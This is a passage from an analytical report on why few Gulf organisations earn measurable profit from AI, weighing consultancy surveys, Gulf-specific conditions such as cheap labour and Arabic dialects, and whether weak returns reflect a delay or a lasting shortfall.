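The report's evidence on data quality is weaker still. It includes the 53 percent of respondents who considered inaccuracy a relevant risk, which the report describes as a barrier. Even if inaccuracy is a barrier, it may not come from poor data, because a chatbot can invent an answer when the company's records are perfect. The chart comparing risks over time also appears to have the wrong date. Its "2023" figures for cybersecurity, regulatory compliance and inaccuracy are identical to those in the 2024 report, and they come from 122 answers,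 although the 2023 survey had only 119 respondents.

The explanation is still plausible, since a company whose customer records sit in five incompatible systems will struggle to automate customer service. But its board cannot use the survey to estimate how much earnings would rise if the company fixed those records.

### Surveys by firms that sell the remedy

Other Gulf surveys find similar weaknesses. Roland Berger (2026), a consultancy, surveyed senior decision-makers and found that nearly 80 percent of organisations had included AI in their strategic plans, but only about a third had a data strategy for the whole organisation. Fewer than one in three had the operating model and formal governance to scale AI. Its press release does not give the number of respondents.

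The 80 percent includes 29 percent whose strategy was still under development, according to Roland Berger's *AI across the Gulf* (2026). The summary also reports that funding often stops after pilots because organisations do not measure the impact clearly. If so, poor measurement could hold down the 11 percent figure both by stopping good pilots from growing and by leaving directors with no measured value to report.

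*With strong foundations in place, the Gulf now faces its AI execution* (2026), an article on a consulting news site partnered with Roland Berger, gives shares for three barriers: resistance to change (42 percent), poor cooperation between departments (40 percent) and weak performance management (39 percent). Technology readiness and data quality were common problems in Saudi Arabia, while resistance to change stood out in the United Arab Emirates and talent gaps ranked higher in Qatar. A single remedy may therefore suit few Gulf organisations.

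IDC's *The Rise of Agentic AI in the GCC* (2025) describes its method more fully. IDC, a technology research company, surveyed 226 organisations with more than 100 employees in August 2025, choosing five industries that it thought likely to adopt AI agents. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells cloud computing, and e&, an Emirati telecoms group, commissioned the work. Among the results:

- 45 percent of organisations believed they lacked the data maturity for AI projects;
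- 40 percent of IT teams lacked expertise in designing agents;
- 37 percent named a lack of leadership buy-in among their top three strategic challenges.

The last result seems to conflict with McKinsey's finding that 72 percent of organisations without large gains had committed leaders. However, IDC asked specifically about agents, and leaders can support AI in general while doubting agents. The choice of respondents may also matter, since people at each level of an organisation may see the problem at the other. McKinsey surveyed executives and directors, while IDC interviewed senior technology leaders, some of whom said that top management often refuses to acknowledge resistance to change.

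IDC's wording also favours one explanation. The full option was a lack of buy-in "due to limited understanding" of the value of agents, so a board that understood agents but had decided they were not worth the price had no obvious answer to choose. In another question, IDC asked which benefits organisations hoped for or had started to see, and 64 percent chose higher productivity. The text then says that most organisations "report measurable benefits", although some of them had only hoped for those benefits.

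Roland Berger and the sponsors of IDC's report, like McKinsey, sell remedies for the weaknesses these surveys find. Roland Berger recommends readiness assessments and AI road maps, which are typical consulting work. IDC's report ends by promoting its sponsors' joint services. Murat, Samuel and Yousuf's *IDC MarketScape* (2025) assesses firms that sell AI services in the Gulf, and PwC distributes an excerpt.

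Survey findings can be reworded in ways that help sellers. In IDC's survey, 60 percent of organisations used or planned to use agent tools from consulting and IT service providers. That could mean buying a tool from an IT supplier, which is different from hiring a consultant. But IDC's own text describes these organisations as working, or planning to work, with consulting partners to identify, design and deploy uses for agents. Infomineo repeated this description, with "strategies" in place of uses, just before describing its own services.

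The sellers have a reasonable reply. Their surveys used different samples and still found many of the same weaknesses, and their clients presumably know their own problems. A doctor who sells treatment can still make a correct diagnosis. Surveys from other firms that sell data or AI services support this up to a point:

- IBM found that advanced data skills were the top challenge for 54 percent of data leaders in the Middle East and Africa, up from 28 percent in 2023, according to Middle East AI News' *AI ambitions outpace data readiness in MEA*.
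- In PwC's survey, only 16 percent of Gulf chief executives agreed that their most-used AI tools could reach all relevant documents and data, compared with 29 percent across the Middle East, according to Middle East AI News' *Middle East CEOs lead globally in AI adoption*.
- Cloudera, which sells a data platform, found that poor integration into daily work was the main cause of weak returns in Saudi Arabia, at 29 percent. Data quality came to 15 percent, according to Channel Post MEA's *Cloudera Reveals 62% of Saudi Leaders are Failing to Use their Data*.

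BCG's Gulf study also found that technology, data, operating models and people were lagging. KPMG's *Challenges in data management and the role of cloud platforms* (2024) appears to be an exception, as only 4 percent of technology leaders in the United Arab Emirates reported skills shortages, compared with 10 percent worldwide. However, the Emirati answers add up to 100 percent, so each respondent probably named only one main challenge, and skills could still have been a lesser problem for many of them.

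Evidence from the World Bank, which does not sell AI services, also suggests a skills shortage. *Shifting gears* reports that 14.5 percent of firms in the Middle East and North Africa provide formal training, compared with 41.1 percent in high-income countries. However, the region is much larger and mostly poorer than the Gulf, and the training may not be related to AI.

The agreement makes it likely that these weaknesses are common. It is much weaker evidence that they cause the low returns, because these results do not compare similar organisations before and after they fixed the problem. More surveys without that comparison would add little evidence of cause.

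### Conditions specific to the Gulf

Conditions found only in the Gulf cannot be the main reason for a pattern that also appears worldwide. They could still hold back particular Gulf organisations, or cancel out advantages such as large AI budgets.

Cheap migrant labour is the explanation with the clearest economic logic. Hertog argues in *The future of migrant work in the GCC* that employers have less reason to automate work when workers cost little. In 2012, wages made up only 32 percent of the United Arab Emirates' economic output outside government and oil, while in other economies they typically make up 60 percent or more of output.

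Suppose a system that processes invoices costs 100,000 riyals a year and does the work of two clerks. A company that pays each clerk 40,000 riyals a year would lose 20,000 a year by replacing them, while one that pays each clerk 150,000 would gain 200,000. The two companies could use the same AI equally well and report opposite results.

Erumban and Al-Mejren (2024), in *Expatriate jobs and productivity*, support the claim about cost. Using industry data from Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, they found that migrants were both cheaper and more productive than nationals, so each unit of output cost less in wages. But Hertog offers the link with automation as a hypothesis, and notes that highly skilled migrants often cost as much in the Gulf as in advanced economies. Cheap labour may explain low savings in basic clerical work or building maintenance, but not why an AI tool for software engineers would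 earn less in Dubai than in London.

State ownership may also help explain the gap. In a presentation to Arab finance officials, the International Monetary Fund reported that state-owned firms in the Middle East and North Africa were less profitable and less productive than private ones, and that a larger state presence was associated with weaker competition and less private investment (IMF, 2022). A company with few competitors and cheap loans may feel little pressure to turn saved hours into lower costs. In AGBI's *Gulf digitalisation growth barely moving productivity needle* (2025), the economist Nasser Saidi blamed weak Gulf productivity on a small private sector and low spending on research.

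The Gulf evidence on AI does not fully fit this explanation. Aramco and ADNOC are state-controlled and have deployed AI widely, and Roland Berger found that over 90 percent of public-sector organisations had an AI strategy or were developing one, compared with 75 percent in the private sector. Low profits would also make McKinsey's threshold easier to reach, because it is measured as a share of earnings. State ownership might therefore reduce the money gained from AI and still raise the share of earnings that a director attributes to it.

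Language matters most where customers speak or write to the system. Arabic is the world's sixth most-spoken language but appears in about 0.6 percent of pages in two 2025 releases of Common Crawl, a large web archive, according to *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025). The shortage affects everyday speech in particular. *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025) tested language models on the same questions in English, Modern Standard Arabic (the formal written language) and several Arabic dialects, and average accuracy was lower in every dialect than in the other two.

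*Mizan* (2026) found a gap of 14 to 18 points for Iraqi Arabic in every current system it tested. Iraq is outside the Gulf Cooperation Council, and results for the Gulf's own dialects may be better. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), an AI judge gave GPT-5 about 4.5 out of 5 for both Saudi and Emirati Arabic.

None of these studies measured profit. Suppose dialect caused a telecoms company's AI system to fail on an extra 150,000 of its million customer calls a year. If staff then handled each of those calls at a cost of 10 riyals, the company would lose 1.5 million riyals a year in savings. That could matter to the call centre's budget while barely affecting a large company's earnings. A trading firm that works in English would not have this loss.

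Data residency rules, which determine where an organisation may store its data, can prevent it from using some AI services. McKinsey's 2023 report said that regulators in some Gulf countries barred certain financial data from public cloud systems abroad, and its 2024 report added that cloud providers were not yet well established throughout the region. A bank that cannot use these services might have to run a weaker model on its own computers or buy expensive equipment.

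Computer Weekly's *Data residency becomes the GCC’s next AI battleground* reports that organisations are increasingly asking where their data is kept as they put AI agents into important systems. Intelligent CIO Middle East reports that IDC and AWS have warned that strict data residency rules may limit access to advanced AI in global data centres. AWS benefits from looser rules and also from strict ones it can meet, because it and e& sell a cloud service that keeps sensitive data inside the United Arab Emirates. As such services spread, data residency rules should explain the gap at fewer organisations.

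Official data on the whole economy do not yet show which of these explanations is right. Ben Tahar and Ben Slimane (2026), in *Digital Transformation, Employment, and Productivity in GCC Countries*, found that greater digitalisation went with lower labour productivity in the six Gulf states from 2000 to 2022. They suggest that skills shortages, unchanged working processes and reliance on expatriate labour may be reasons. But they also cite a study covering 2000 to 2023 that found the opposite, with gains that were larger under better government and smaller where oil income mattered more. Both studies measure digitalisation broadly, and neither isolates AI.

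### How to find the cause

An experiment inside one large organisation would be the cleanest test. Suppose a bank gives all 60 of its branches the same AI assistant, then picks 30 at random to receive training and redesigned work processes straight away while the other 30 wait six months. Random selection makes it unlikely that the better-managed branches all end up in one group, and the bank can compare costs from its accounts instead of asking managers how well things went.

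If costs fall by 4 percent in the first group and 1 percent in the second, the best estimate of the saving from training and redesign is 3 percentage points. Whether 60 branches are enough depends on how much the changes in cost vary between branches. If their standard deviation is 4 points, the standard error of the difference is 4 × √(1/30 + 1/30), or about 1 point, so a 3-point effect would be easy to distinguish from chance variation. The bank would then subtract the cost of the programme, which could be larger than the saving.

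One bank's result might not apply to an oil company or a ministry. A government that subsidises AI training could extend the test by choosing companies by lottery when too many eligible ones apply, then tracking the audited accounts of both winners and losers. Where a lottery is impossible, researchers could assess the capabilities of several hundred organisations before they introduce AI and measure their earnings later. This would show whether the capabilities came before the earnings, though well-managed companies might still do better for other reasons.

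Changes in the law could help test the Gulf explanations. The National's *Should the Gulf Countries Decrease Low-Skilled Immigration?* describes research on American farms that lost Mexican workers after a policy change in 1964. Where machines were available for a crop, farmers bought them instead of raising wages; for other crops, they produced less. Quotas for employing nationals in Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia also make labour more expensive. If cheap labour is holding back the returns from AI, companies whose quota suddenly rises should begin to save more from automation than similar companies whose quota stays the same.

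## Whether the gap is a delay or a lasting shortfall

Weak returns in 2025 could mean that Gulf organisations have not earned much from AI yet, or that most of them never will. On the delay view, organisations first pay for data, training and new processes, then profit some years later. On the shortfall view, profits stay small because AI saves little, running costs use up the savings, or the benefit goes to workers, customers and suppliers.

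An equation in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) separates the two views. In simplified form, a company's productivity gain from AI is:

gain = δ(u) × h(t − a)

Here u is how heavily the company uses AI, and δ(u) is the gain it will eventually get from that level of use. The company adopted AI in year a, and t is the current year. The function h rises from 0 to 1 as the gain phases in. A company with a gain of 1 percent today could be on its way to 10 percent, with h at 0.1, or it could already have reached its limit of 1 percent, with h at 1. A single measurement of the gain can't distinguish these cases, but over several years at the same level of use, the gain would grow in the first case and stay at 1 percent in the second.

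| | Delay | Lasting shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | Earn much more from AI than recent adopters | Earn little more than recent adopters |
| A company followed over time | Loses money at first, then gains a lot | Soon reaches a small gain and stays there |
| Large gains across the economy | Spread a few years after scaling does | Stay rare however far scaling spreads |

Both views can be right, each about different organisations.

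### The productivity J-curve

The best-known version of the delay view comes from Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in *The Productivity J-Curve*. They argue that a technology with uses throughout the economy, such as AI, needs large investments in new processes, products and skills. National accounts measure many of these investments poorly. A company that spends a year retraining staff seems to be using more labour to produce the same output, so its measured productivity falls. Later the trained staff produce more, and because the accounts recorded no investment, measured productivity growth exceeds actual growth. On a graph, the fall and later rise form a J.

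Profit can dip for a similar reason. A company can spread the cost of a building over decades, but it usually has to count training and reorganisation as costs straight away. The table gives figures for two hypothetical companies, A and B, in millions of riyals. Each would earn 100 million a year without AI, and both spend the same amounts on data, training and new processes.

| Year | Spending by each | A's saving | Effect on A's earnings | B's saving | Effect on B's earnings |
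|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | +4 | 3 | +1 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | +8 | 3 | +2 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | +8 | 3 | +2 |

Company A illustrates a delay and company B a lasting shortfall, but their accounts are identical for the first two years. By year 4, AI produces about 7 percent of A's earnings, enough to pass McKinsey's test. B never gets near 5 percent, and after five years it is still 8 million riyals worse off than if it had never bought the AI.

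Managers can also use the J-curve to excuse any bad year as part of the expected dip. The delay view is testable only if its supporters say how long the dip should last. Soni's estimate that transforming a company takes one to four years gives a rough deadline. If organisations that were already scaling AI in 2025 still earn little from it in 2029, delay will be a poor explanation.

### McKinsey's results a year later

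Among organisations using AI worldwide, the share scaling it rose from 38 to 44 percent between McKinsey's 2025 and 2026 surveys. The share of respondents who were high performers stayed at about 6 percent. This seems to support the shortfall view, because large gains did not become more common as scaling increased.

However, the surveys are too small to settle the question. In 2025, about 33 percent of all respondents worked for organisations that were scaling AI, and at most about 18 percent of that group were high performers. By 2026, the group had grown to about 39 percent of respondents. If 18 percent of the newcomers had become high performers immediately, the share of high performers among all respondents would have risen only from 6 to about 7 percent. In samples of this size, chance could hide a change of up to about 1.5 points. The flat result is therefore compatible with a long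 delay, no delay, or a lasting shortfall.

McKinsey already has the data for a better test, because 552 people answered both surveys. Tinkoff and colleagues used this group to check their year-on-year comparisons. They could also report whether the organisations that were scaling AI in 2025 attributed more of their earnings to it in 2026.

### How personal gains disappear

In the 2026 survey, 80 percent of respondents who used AI in their own work said it had made them more productive, but only 37 percent of all respondents attributed any EBIT to AI. Similarly, in a survey of 3,235 senior leaders by Deloitte, another consultancy, 66 percent reported productivity gains from AI but only 20 percent reported revenue growth, according to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*.

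The Next Web cites research by Workday, a business software company, which found that reviewing and correcting AI output takes up 37 to 40 percent of the time AI saves. An employee who saves five hours a week before these checks would keep about three.

When AI speeds up one step in a process, the next step may also be unable to keep up. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms using records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings. Because the firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not. The tools raised coding productivity, but software output rose by less. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, where reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code changes. If a team's reviewers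 can approve 100 code changes a week, programmers who write 150 still release only 100.

Even a real saving may be too small to notice in a company's profit. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, about 41 percent of respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management said it had cut costs there, but most of them put the cut at 10 percent or less. Suppose a retailer earns 100 million riyals on sales of 1,000 million, and its supply chain team costs 36 million. Cutting that cost by 8 percent would save about 2.9 million, or 2.9 percent of earnings.

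AI has reduced workforces less often than McKinsey's survey respondents expected. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14 percent reported that it had, so few organisations have turned saved hours into a smaller workforce.

Competition could make the shortfall permanent. For example, two engineering firms in Doha might each charge 1 million riyals for a design that costs them 900,000. If only one firm uses AI to cut that cost to 800,000, its profit doubles to 200,000 per design. Once both use it, they may undercut each other until the price is 900,000 and each earns 100,000 again. Both firms are then more productive, but their customers receive the whole benefit.

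Bottlenecks fit the delay view because a company can fix them by hiring reviewers or redesigning the process, but it cannot fix competition that way. Early adopters' profits may rise and then fall back once rivals catch up, which fits neither view in its simple form.

### Running costs

AI companies often charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, so the bill grows with use. One in five respondents in McKinsey's 2026 survey said running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* gives two examples: Uber spent its entire annual AI budget in four months, and Accenture asked its staff to stop using AI for basic tasks.

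A company that limits its use of AI may still profit from it. If an agent costs 2 riyals per task, a company should use it for tasks where it saves 5 riyals and stop using it where it saves 1. High performers were about three times as likely as others to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents, probably because they used the agents so much.

It is unclear whether these costs will fall. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year. But Michael Chui, who co-wrote McKinsey's report, notes that companies' use of tokens has grown faster than the price per token has dropped. If a company doesn't budget for this growth, a profitable pilot could lose money when it is scaled up.

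### Studies of individual companies

American factories provide the best evidence that the early dip is real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on two surveys conducted with the US Census Bureau, covering 2017 and 2021 and linked to official business records. One of its two datasets follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms. The researchers built an index of how much AI each factory used. A factory one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity, which is output compared with all the labour, equipment and materials used.

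When McElheran and colleagues tried to isolate cause and effect, they estimated a much larger loss of about 44 percent. This estimate applies only to businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had the expertise, and the researchers do not treat it as typical. They also found that factories using AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, so the losses were not just an accounting effect. Older factories did worst, and about half of their loss came from dropping management practices that had worked well.

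The later gains were smaller but were in the direction the J-curve predicts. Among younger factories, one standard deviation more AI use went with about 2 percent higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. But this result covers only factories that survived, so it may overstate the benefit of adoption by leaving out those that adopted AI and then closed. The researchers also did not know the exact year each factory adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they could not say when the average factory recovered its losses.

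Executives report very small gains so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The survey used established panels, three of them run by central banks, with samples designed to be representative, so its results are a more reliable guide to ordinary firms than McKinsey's. Sixty-nine percent of the firms used AI, but 89 percent of executives said it had not affected productivity over the past three years.

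The average reported gain was 0.29 percent over those three years, and executives expected 1.4 percent over the next three. Both figures are approximate because respondents chose from five categories, and the researchers counted every "small" gain as 2.5 percent and every "large" one as 7.5 percent. An executive whose firm had gained 0.3 percent would probably not have noticed and would have answered "no impact".

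Press reports often say that 80 percent of executives saw no effect, because Yotzov and colleagues wrote "over 80%" in their first abstract. The Next Web describes the figure as a share of companies "actively using AI", but the survey also counted firms that did not use AI. If all the firms that reported an effect used AI, about 84 percent of the firms using AI saw no effect.

Even the expected productivity gain would leave a typical company below McKinsey's threshold. Suppose a company has sales of 1,000 million riyals, wages of 300 million and earnings of 100 million. If AI makes labour 1.4 percent more productive and the company reduces its payroll to match, it saves about 4 million riyals, or 4 percent of earnings, before paying for the AI. With the gain reported so far, it would save less than 1 million.

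Forecasts are weak evidence for the delay view; McKinsey's respondents, for example, overestimated job cuts. A newer result from the British panel is better evidence. In November 2026, the Bank of England reported that firms in the panel put AI's contribution to productivity at about 0.5 percent over the past three years (Heaton, 2026, *Half a per cent in three years*). The gain is still small, but it is up from no more than 0.29 percent in the earlier survey.

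*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026) estimated a much larger effect in Europe, where AI raised labour productivity by 4 percent. Researchers from the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank used data on over 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Successful firms may be more likely to buy AI, which would distort a direct comparison between firms that use it and firms that don't. The researchers therefore matched each European firm with similar American firms and used the American firms' adoption rate to predict the European firm's.

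The method works only if American adoption is related to European productivity through AI alone. That could be wrong if the same industries also benefited from something else on both continents, such as better cloud software. The gains were concentrated in medium and large firms. Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real* reports that 45 percent of large firms had deployed AI, compared with 24 percent of small ones.

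Output per worker rose 4 percent at the European firms, but not all of that gain became profit. The firms employed as many people as before, paid higher wages and had more capital per worker, so part of the gain went to employees and part had to pay for equipment and software. This supports a version of the shortfall view in which AI raises productivity but owners keep only some of the benefit.

By contrast, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) found in Danish payroll records that employment at firms that adopted AI in 2023 was 6 percent below the expected level after two years, relative to firms that had not adopted it, and 11 percent below by late 2025. The firms hired fewer people, and wages did not change. The growing effect fits the delay view, since a company that saves labour by not replacing leavers has to wait for people to leave. But the whole effect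 came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, and lower employment does not prove higher profit.

The delay may be short when someone else does the preparation. In 2024, a Chinese e-commerce platform added generative AI to the software that shops use to run their businesses. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared small shops that used the AI with similar ones that did not, and found that it raised monthly sales by 51.6 percent. The platform supplied the models and the data, so no shop had to start its own data project. Higher sales do not necessarily mean higher profit, but the result suggests that a Gulf café or clothing shop might gain more from AI inside its payment or delivery app than from a separate chatbot.

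National figures do not yet show whether the gap is a delay or a lasting shortfall. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, but that aggregate data do not clearly show its effects. The study covered 490,000 earnings calls, according to Lichtenberg's *Fed study* (2026). Executives have an obvious reason to sound optimistic on such calls. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has had only a small effect on total US productivity so far, and that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread, but they think large, lasting effects are likely.

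### The claim that 95 percent saw no return

The Gulf's 11 percent often appears alongside a more extreme figure. In 2025, Project NANDA, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *The GenAI Divide*, which said that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The Next Web and many other outlets repeated the figure without describing the report's method.

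The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and collected 153 survey answers from senior leaders at conferences. None of these was a random sample. In the 5 percent of organisations that succeeded, users or executives said that a specialised AI tool already in use had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The other 95 percent included organisations that had never tried such a tool.

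The report found that about 60 percent of organisations had looked into specialised tools, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had succeeded. About one in four of those that ran a pilot therefore succeeded. A larger share of organisations, about 40 percent, had deployed general chatbots, though deployment alone does not show a return.

The researchers looked for returns six months after the pilot. Company A in the J-curve example would have failed that test, despite earning 8 million riyals a year from AI by year 4. Project NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommended such systems. The 95 percent figure is therefore poor evidence for a lasting shortfall, and it is not specific to the Gulf.

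### Whether older results still apply

All these studies describe AI older than what companies can buy in late 2026. The American factories used AI for tasks such as inspecting products and forecasting sales, before large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, were in common use. Yotzov and colleagues asked about a period that began around the launch of ChatGPT. Even the Gulf survey is more than a year old. Carollo and colleagues note that new models can complete longer and longer software tasks.

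The older results are therefore a poor guide to how large the gains could become. Yotzov and colleagues cite one economist's estimate that AI will raise US total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. They also cite a 2023 estimate that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 16 percent over a decade. Neither estimate could account for what agents do now, and the lower one looks more doubtful as models take on whole tasks.

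Findings about how organisations adjust should last longer. A company still has to decide who checks an agent's work and who is responsible when the agent pays the wrong supplier. In Chen and Stratton's study, agents sped up coding, but the code was then held up at review. Better models may eventually do much of the reviewing too, but managers will still have to decide when to trust them.

Rapid progress could also prolong the dip. A bank that rebuilt its call centre around a chatbot in 2024 might rebuild it around agents in 2026 and again two years later. Each change would bring new costs before the previous one had paid for itself. The bank could earn little from AI for years, even though each system was better than the last.

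The evidence favours delay as an explanation for small productivity gains, because the gains are growing in the British panel and the models keep improving. It gives less reason to expect large profits, since wages, software bills and competition can absorb much of the benefit. The share of organisations that pass McKinsey's test may well rise, but it could stay far below the share that use AI, even if the technology works as well as its sellers promise.

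### Gulf budgets

Many of the Gulf organisations were surveyed early in their use of AI. The share using it rose from 62 percent in the 2023 survey to 84 percent in the 2025 survey. If the two samples are comparable, at least a quarter of the users in 2025 had started within the previous two years or so. On the delay view, few of these newcomers should have made large profits from AI by then.

The 89 percent of Gulf respondents who planned bigger AI budgets apparently expected the value to come later. In a worldwide McKinsey survey in 2026, 60 percent of respondents at organisations using AI expected to invest more. The surveys were nine months apart, so the comparison is loose, but Gulf executives seem unusually willing to keep spending. If the shortfall is lasting, they will also lose more money than others.

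Bigger budgets can reduce the measured return at first. Suppose a company earns 100 million riyals, including a net gain of 6 million from AI, and then spends another 3 million on staff training. Its net gain falls to 3 million, so it no longer passes the 5 percent test if its director deducts costs. A future survey could find fewer value realizers because organisations are investing more.

War has made later profit figures harder to interpret. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) noted that the conflict in the Middle East was in its ninth month and that energy prices were still rising. Because McKinsey's test depends on total earnings, an oil company's windfall or a hotel's lost bookings could change the 11 percent figure even if the value of AI stayed the same.

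### The trillion-dollar estimate

In October 2026, the World Economic Forum and Bain & Company estimated that AI could be worth $1 trillion by 2030 to the Middle East and North Africa, a region much larger than the Gulf, according to MEED's *AI could unlock $1tn for Mena by 2030* (2026). MEED describes a wide gap between ambition and adoption, with Gulf organisations still piloting AI tools in banking, energy and government. The estimate therefore assumes that adoption catches up and is not a forecast from current results.

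The $1 trillion in the headline could be a yearly gain or a total over several years, and the difference is very large. The table uses an assumed regional output of $5 trillion a year, which is very roughly the current level. For comparison, the last row applies the 0.8 percent rise in output that executives in the four-country survey expected AI to bring over three years.

| Assumption | Gain in 2030 | Share of output |
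|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion a year by 2030 | $1 trillion | 20% |
| $1 trillion in total from 2027 to 2030, rising steadily | $400 billion | 8% |
| The gain that executives in four countries expected | $40 billion | 0.8% |

Even the lower reading of the estimate is ten times what those executives expected. Large gains from new AI companies or data centres could account for some of the difference, because the executives were asked only about their own firms. If transforming a company takes up to four years, most large organisations would have to start almost immediately to get the full benefit by 2030.

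Trends MENA cites an older, lower PwC estimate of $320 billion for the Middle East by 2030. In PwC's *The Middle East’s time to lead is now*, the best and worst scenarios for the region's whole economy in 2035 are $232 billion apart. If the $1 trillion is a yearly figure, it is more than four times that difference. PwC's worst scenario may already include some gains from AI, so the comparison is not exact, but it shows how much such totals depend on their assumptions.

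None of these totals forecasts company profit. If AI lowers prices, an economist can count customers' savings as a benefit even when no company's earnings rise. The region could gain hundreds of billions of dollars from AI while most of its companies still fail McKinsey's test. A board should therefore not use the $1 trillion figure to justify its own AI budget.

### Data centres for foreign customers

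Gulf governments also hope to earn money by supplying computing power. Sultan Al Jaber, the UAE's industry minister and ADNOC's chief executive, has said the AI race is about "gigawatts" as well as code. In 2025, G42 and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt group of data centres in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate.

Weak returns at local companies matter little to a data centre with mostly foreign customers. Suppose a centre needs $1 billion a year to cover its costs and make a reasonable profit, and it gets $900 million from foreign customers and $100 million from local ones. If local demand halves, the centre loses 5 percent of its revenue. If local customers supplied $700 million of the $1 billion instead, it would lose 35 percent.

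Weak returns worldwide are a bigger threat, because foreign customers may also cut back. According to a JPMorgan analysis cited by The Next Web, current investment in AI infrastructure would need $650 billion in annual revenue to earn a 10 percent return. Gulf data centres compete for that revenue with centres in the United States and elsewhere. Cheap energy helps the Gulf centres, but war and American limits on chip exports could hurt them.

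Customers may keep buying computing power even if AI never adds much to their profits. The two engineering firms in Doha would both have to keep paying for AI after competition removed their extra profit, because a firm that stopped would have higher costs than its rival. The shortfall view could therefore be right about most users of AI even if the companies that supply it do well.

A data centre can be profitable even if the local economy has not learned to use AI. If a government builds one to earn export income, it should judge the project by its contracts, its energy costs and how soon the chips need replacing. If the aim is to make local companies more productive, the low share of organisations earning measurable value from AI is a reason to ask whether some of the money would do more good in training, data and better software for small firms.
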